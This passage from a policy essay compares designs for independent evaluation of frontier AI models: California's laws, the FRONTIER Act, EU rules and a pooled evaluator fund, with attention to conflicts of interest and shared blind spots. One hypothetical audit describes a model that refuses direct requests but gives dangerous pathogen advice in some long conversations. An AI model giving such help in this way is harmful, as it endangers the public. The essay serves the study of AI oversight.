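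The EU's code of practice leaves more to developers. Those that sign it appoint their own outside evaluators for the most capable models, and may go without them if an early search finds nobody qualified. The Commission's power to appoint someone else is therefore mainly a check on the developers' choices, and it will work only if the Commission uses it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Its sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats, and the House referred it to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

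The bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The IVO could find a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the auditor found that the developer had followed its framework.

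The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, describes the IVO's work as ongoing, with access to unredacted records at any time. Kalkar and colleagues describe an assessment every six months. Both descriptions could be right if the IVO worked continuously and reported twice a year.

A new official at the Commerce Department would license IVOs, with advice from expert panels. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, disclose its funding and review its own staff and leaders for industry ties. An organisation whose income comes from three or four developers might not pass this test. The official would have to decide whether developers' fees count against independence, and if they did, few applicants could qualify.

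The bill provides for a stronger response to a bad result than California's laws do. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who could then suspend the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require new evidence.

Lenient IVOs would also risk losing their licences, because the department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would encourage IVOs to report flaws in writing. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable flaw to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder for readers to find.

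### Private regulators that compete

The idea behind these licences appeared earlier in *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. For driverless cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate and let private regulators compete to find the cheapest way of meeting it. A regulator whose clients had too many accidents would lose its licence.

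Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. It wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", because testing methods written into a statute would soon be out of date. This is a good argument against fixed methods, and government agencies tend to update their rules slowly.

A government cannot judge verifiers by waiting for AI catastrophes, as it might judge car safety by counting accidents. Suppose the models approved by a lenient verifier have a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and those approved by a strict one have a 0.2 per cent chance. After ten years, the lenient verifier would still have an 82 per cent chance of a clean record (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), compared with 98 per cent for the strict one. Developers, meanwhile, could see at once which verifier was cheaper and easier to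 satisfy. Competition for their business could then make verifiers more lenient, as competition between rating agencies seems to have done with bond ratings. A government would therefore have to check the verifiers' work directly, which would require the expertise it had hoped to buy from the market.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could ask one of them to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by users' misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer for damages. Ball wants several bodies so that they can try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He would also require their staff to sell any holdings in the industry and limit how many staff could come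 from the industry.

Giving up these lawsuits would mean losing a form of external challenge. An injured person wants nothing from the developer except compensation, does not need its permission to sue, and can obtain its internal documents through a court. A certifier chosen by the developer is much easier to influence. Ball replies that courts and ordinary regulators are likely to adapt too slowly while AI is changing so fast, and that a voluntary system has to compete with existing law. But developers would presumably join when the legal protection was worth more to them than the cost of certification, whether or not certification made the public safer.

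### Standards bodies, insurers and graded audits

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the industry would fund. Such a body could have more expertise than a government agency and pay its staff better. But if companies can stop contributing, it has reason not to offend its largest funders. Meta tried to solve this problem for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. It put an initial $130 million into a trust and gave up the right to take it back. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. American law requires public companies to pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and that board can sue them if they refuse. Compulsory fees would make an AI standards body depend much less on companies' willingness to fund it.

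Other proposals would require developers to insure against harm their models might cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested combining compulsory insurance with punitive damages for conduct that risked a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Insurers have a stronger reason than most evaluators to find dangers because they lose money when they miss one, and a strict insurer can charge a risky developer more.

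However, an insurer is liable only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year, but the insurer's is only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. They may rely on the same few evaluators as everyone else and repeat those evaluators' mistakes. Insurance looks more promising for smaller, frequent harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice.

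*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, addresses another weakness, the vagueness of the word "audit", which can mean anything from a week of testing to years of close inspection. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now leads a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer. Like the levels of access that Charnock and colleagues suggest, these would help readers decide how much weight to give a clean result.

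The levels measure how thoroughly an auditor looked, not how safe the company is, and customers could easily confuse the two. A developer might advertise that it had passed a first-level audit without mentioning that such an audit provides little evidence about hidden flaws. No one yet knows how to reach the highest level in practice. Grading is useful because it costs little and works under any payment arrangement, but it does not stop a developer from choosing a sympathetic auditor at each level.

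### A fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want to end the developer's choice altogether. In their design, the law makes companies pay for evaluations through a common fund, and the work proceeds as follows:

1. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified and for which kinds of work.
2. Qualified evaluators bid for an assessment by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
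3. A committee of the fund, whose members serve fixed terms, chooses among the bids. If several are suitable, it rotates the work or runs a competition.
4. The company can object to an evaluator who has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.
5. If the company withholds evidence, an arbitrator decides whether it must hand it over. The evaluator can also report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion.
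6. The fund pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the result, with no bonus for finding more failures.
7. If the company disputes a finding, it must give its reasons. A second panel of evaluators can then review the finding, with money from a protected reserve.

Evaluators may not assess a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it, and evaluation firms may not sell advice to that company. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, while the public gets a statement of the result, what the evaluation covered and its limitations.

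Paying evaluators from a single fund removes the main financial reason for leniency, as the Gujarat trial did. It also concentrates power in one committee, which chooses evaluators for the whole industry. Under issuer-pays, a developer has to win over each evaluator separately, but a company, government or movement that captured this committee could influence every assessment. Even if nobody tried to capture it, the committee might favour people with familiar ideas. Choosing by lot among qualified evaluators, as in Gujarat, would remove that discretion, but a field this small might have only two or three for a given task.

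Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their design do not exist. A government would need an oversight body, a fund, certifiers, an arbitrator and review panels, all of which would compete with the evaluators for the same experts. The government could start with just the fund and the assignment committee, but would then lack the independent re-checks that Gujarat also used.

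The designs compare as follows:

| Question | California's two laws | FRONTIER Act (pending) | Experts appointed under the EU AI Act | Pooled fund of Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer, if it wants one | The developer; its IVO must have a licence | The Commission | A committee of the fund |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | The Commission | The fund, from compulsory company fees |
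| Who may publish? | No duty to publish; the developer receives the report | The public gets a redacted compliance audit | Mainly the Commission | The public gets a statement, not the full report |
| Who can dismiss the evaluator? | The developer can switch; the state can withdraw its approval | The Commerce Department can revoke an IVO's licence; the sponsor's summary mentions no limit on switching | The Commission | The oversight body, but not the company |
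| Which conflicts disqualify? | Financial interests, self-review, job talks, recent employment | Financial interests; for IVOs, dependence on the AI industry | Ties to any AI provider | Shares, advisory work, pay that depends on results |
| Do people or firms rotate? | No rule | None in the sponsor's summary | Panel terms last two years but are renewable | Firms may, if several qualify |
| Who must answer a dissent? | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce considers warnings of imminent catastrophe | The Commission may investigate a panel alert | The company, with reasons; a second panel may review |

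The dissents in the last row are disagreements between evaluators and a company or regulator. None of these designs appears to give a similar right to a member of an evaluation team who disagrees with colleagues. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report that the auditor has broken the law, but an employee who thinks the team chose the wrong test has no violation to report. An AI law could, with little added burden, give evaluators' staff the right to a reasoned reply that employees of the American nuclear regulator have.

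### One bad result under two designs

Suppose an evaluator is auditing a new model three weeks before its release. The model refuses every direct request for help with a dangerous pathogen, but in 6 of 50 long conversations it eventually gives useful advice. The developer argues that textbooks contain the same information.

Under an issuer-pays design with California's rules, the developer has chosen this evaluator from several and is paying it $2 million, a fifth of its yearly income. The fee does not depend on the result, so reporting the six conversations costs the evaluator nothing this year. The evaluator asks for training records to find out how far the problem extends. The developer refuses, and the evaluator notes the missing records in its report, as AB 1405 requires. The developer reads the report, releases the model on schedule and does not publish the finding. The next year it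 hires a different evaluator, so the first one loses a fifth of its income despite having followed every rule, and its competitors have probably noticed.

With a pooled fund, the committee assigned the evaluator, so the developer cannot replace it. An arbitrator orders the developer to hand over some of the training records, which show a similar weakness in chemistry. The developer still disputes the finding. A second panel repeats the test and gets dangerous advice in 8 of 50 conversations, close enough to the first result to support it. The developer retrains the model, the evaluator tests it again, and the public statement describes the original problem and what remains of it. The evaluator's next assignment depends on the quality of its work, not on this developer's opinion of it.

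But all this could easily take longer than three weeks. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence and leave regulators and courts to decide what follows from them. If no regulator can delay the release, the developer can start selling the model while the second panel is still reading the file. The fund protects the evaluator's honesty, but someone else needs the power to act on the result.

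If the evaluator had asked only single questions, it would have found nothing wrong, and the model would have passed under either design. The developer would have had no reason to dispute the result, so the second panel would never have met. Procedures that start with a company's complaint are good at catching false alarms, but they tend to miss dangers that the first evaluation overlooked.

Kalkar and colleagues partly cover this gap by having the oversight body check the quality of randomly chosen evaluations. Its reviewers might notice that the test was too simple, but if they trained with the evaluator, they might consider it normal.

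### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that any licensing or auditing regime will favour the companies already ahead, which is essentially Stigler's argument about regulation in general. The investor Marc Andreessen warned in 2023 that AI executives could use safety rules to form a cartel protected from start-ups and free models.

The simplest objection to audits is that their cost falls hardest on small companies. An audit that costs $5 million a year is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $10 million. Supporters of audits reply that the rules can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act does not require even a compliance audit unless a developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. For such a developer, $5 million a year is at most 1.5 per cent of its average yearly spending on AI. Kalkar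 and colleagues similarly propose charging fees on a sliding scale.

Thresholds go out of date, however. Ball points out that a threshold based on a model's characteristics covers more small firms as computing gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its thresholds every two years, and the department could raise them but not lower them. That protects small developers but somewhat reduces safety. If a later model could do the same harm but be built for a tenth of the price, its developer might never reach the threshold.

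Exemptions do less to limit large companies' influence on the standards themselves. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The agency can also consult start-ups, unions and consumer groups, but only "as appropriate". Large companies can spare engineers for months of meetings, and a standard based on their existing practices would cost them little to meet. Certificates that are formally voluntary can also become necessary if large customers or insurers insist on them.

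The objection about who writes the standards is stronger than the objection about cost, which is weak against rules that apply only to companies with billions of dollars. Having no rules would not necessarily be better for competition, since voluntary evaluations also favour developers that can afford to host evaluators and negotiate terms with them. A legislature could reduce the problem of who writes the standards by reserving places in the working groups for small developers and customers and paying for their time.

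The market for evaluators could close to newcomers in the same way. Licensing fees, security requirements and long applications are easier for a large consultancy to manage than for a small academic team with a new method. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving part of their fund for newcomers. Without such a measure, rules meant to guarantee quality could leave all the work to a handful of similar firms.

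### Few safeguards against uniform judgement

Most of the safeguards in these laws and proposals deal with money and jobs:

| Safeguard | Where it appears | Does it reduce financial pressure? | Does it reduce shared blind spots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that does not depend on the result | SB 813, pooled fund | Yes | No |
| Bans on financial interests | AB 1405, FRONTIER Act, pooled fund | Yes | No |
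| Limits on job talks and recent employment | AB 1405 | Yes | Slightly |
| Disclosure of funding | SB 813, FRONTIER Act | Yes | Slightly, by revealing shared funders |
| A cap on staff from industry | Ball | Yes | Partly |
| Someone other than the developer chooses | EU, pooled fund | Yes | Only if they choose people who differ |
| Loss of licence for obsolete methods | FRONTIER Act | No | Partly |
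| Mixed professional backgrounds | Pooled fund | No | Partly |
| Hidden tests of evaluators' skill | Pooled fund | No | Yes, for flaws that someone thought to include |

Hidden tests come closest to a direct remedy. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do, so that evaluators do not know when they are being tested. Like other planted flaws, these cases could reveal a weakness that all the evaluators shared.

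Some of the rules push evaluators towards uniformity. SB 813 requires the state agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, for consistency, and to avoid duplicated work by accepting reports companies have already commissioned for similar purposes. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. These are sensible ways to save money and make audits comparable, but a second, separate examination is the main protection against a mistake in the first, and a common standard spreads its mistakes to everyone who uses it.

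The FRONTIER Act leaves more room for variety because each IVO would propose its own methods. One developer might hire an IVO that studies models' internal workings, while another might hire one that specialises in attacking safeguards. But the bill only requires each of the largest developers to retain one IVO, so any given model might face a single approach. The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties for catastrophic risks. This would spare developers contradictory demands, but if the federal licensing office had a blind spot, no state could require a different kind of audit to make up for it.

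The bill's definition of catastrophe narrows the work further. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if the model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human control or escapes control. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill from Anthropic that has similar limits, and call such a focus a "developer-defined evaluation agenda". The FRONTIER Act used these limits about three months before the press reported Anthropic's draft, and California enacted similar ones in 2025. The resemblance therefore does not show that Anthropic wrote the agenda, though it does show how one view of which harms matter can spread from law to law with little debate.

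The proposals also have related origins. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. Ball was a Fathom fellow when he published his framework, and Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Advocacy groups often draft bills, and doing so is not improper. But legislators who see the same design in a state bill, a scholarly paper and a federal bill may mistake it for agreement among independent experts.

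Kalkar and colleagues admit they have no solution for evaluators' political or ideological conflicts. Disclosure and recusal can handle conflicts over shareholdings, but a government that asked applicants about their views on AI risk would invite lawsuits over free speech, and applicants could lie. A licensing office could ask about methods instead. It might require a second IVO to examine one model in five with a different kind of test, chosen before either IVO had seen the other's results. The office would then learn how often two licensed evaluators miss different problems. If each examination cost $2 million, this would add an average of $400,000 per model.
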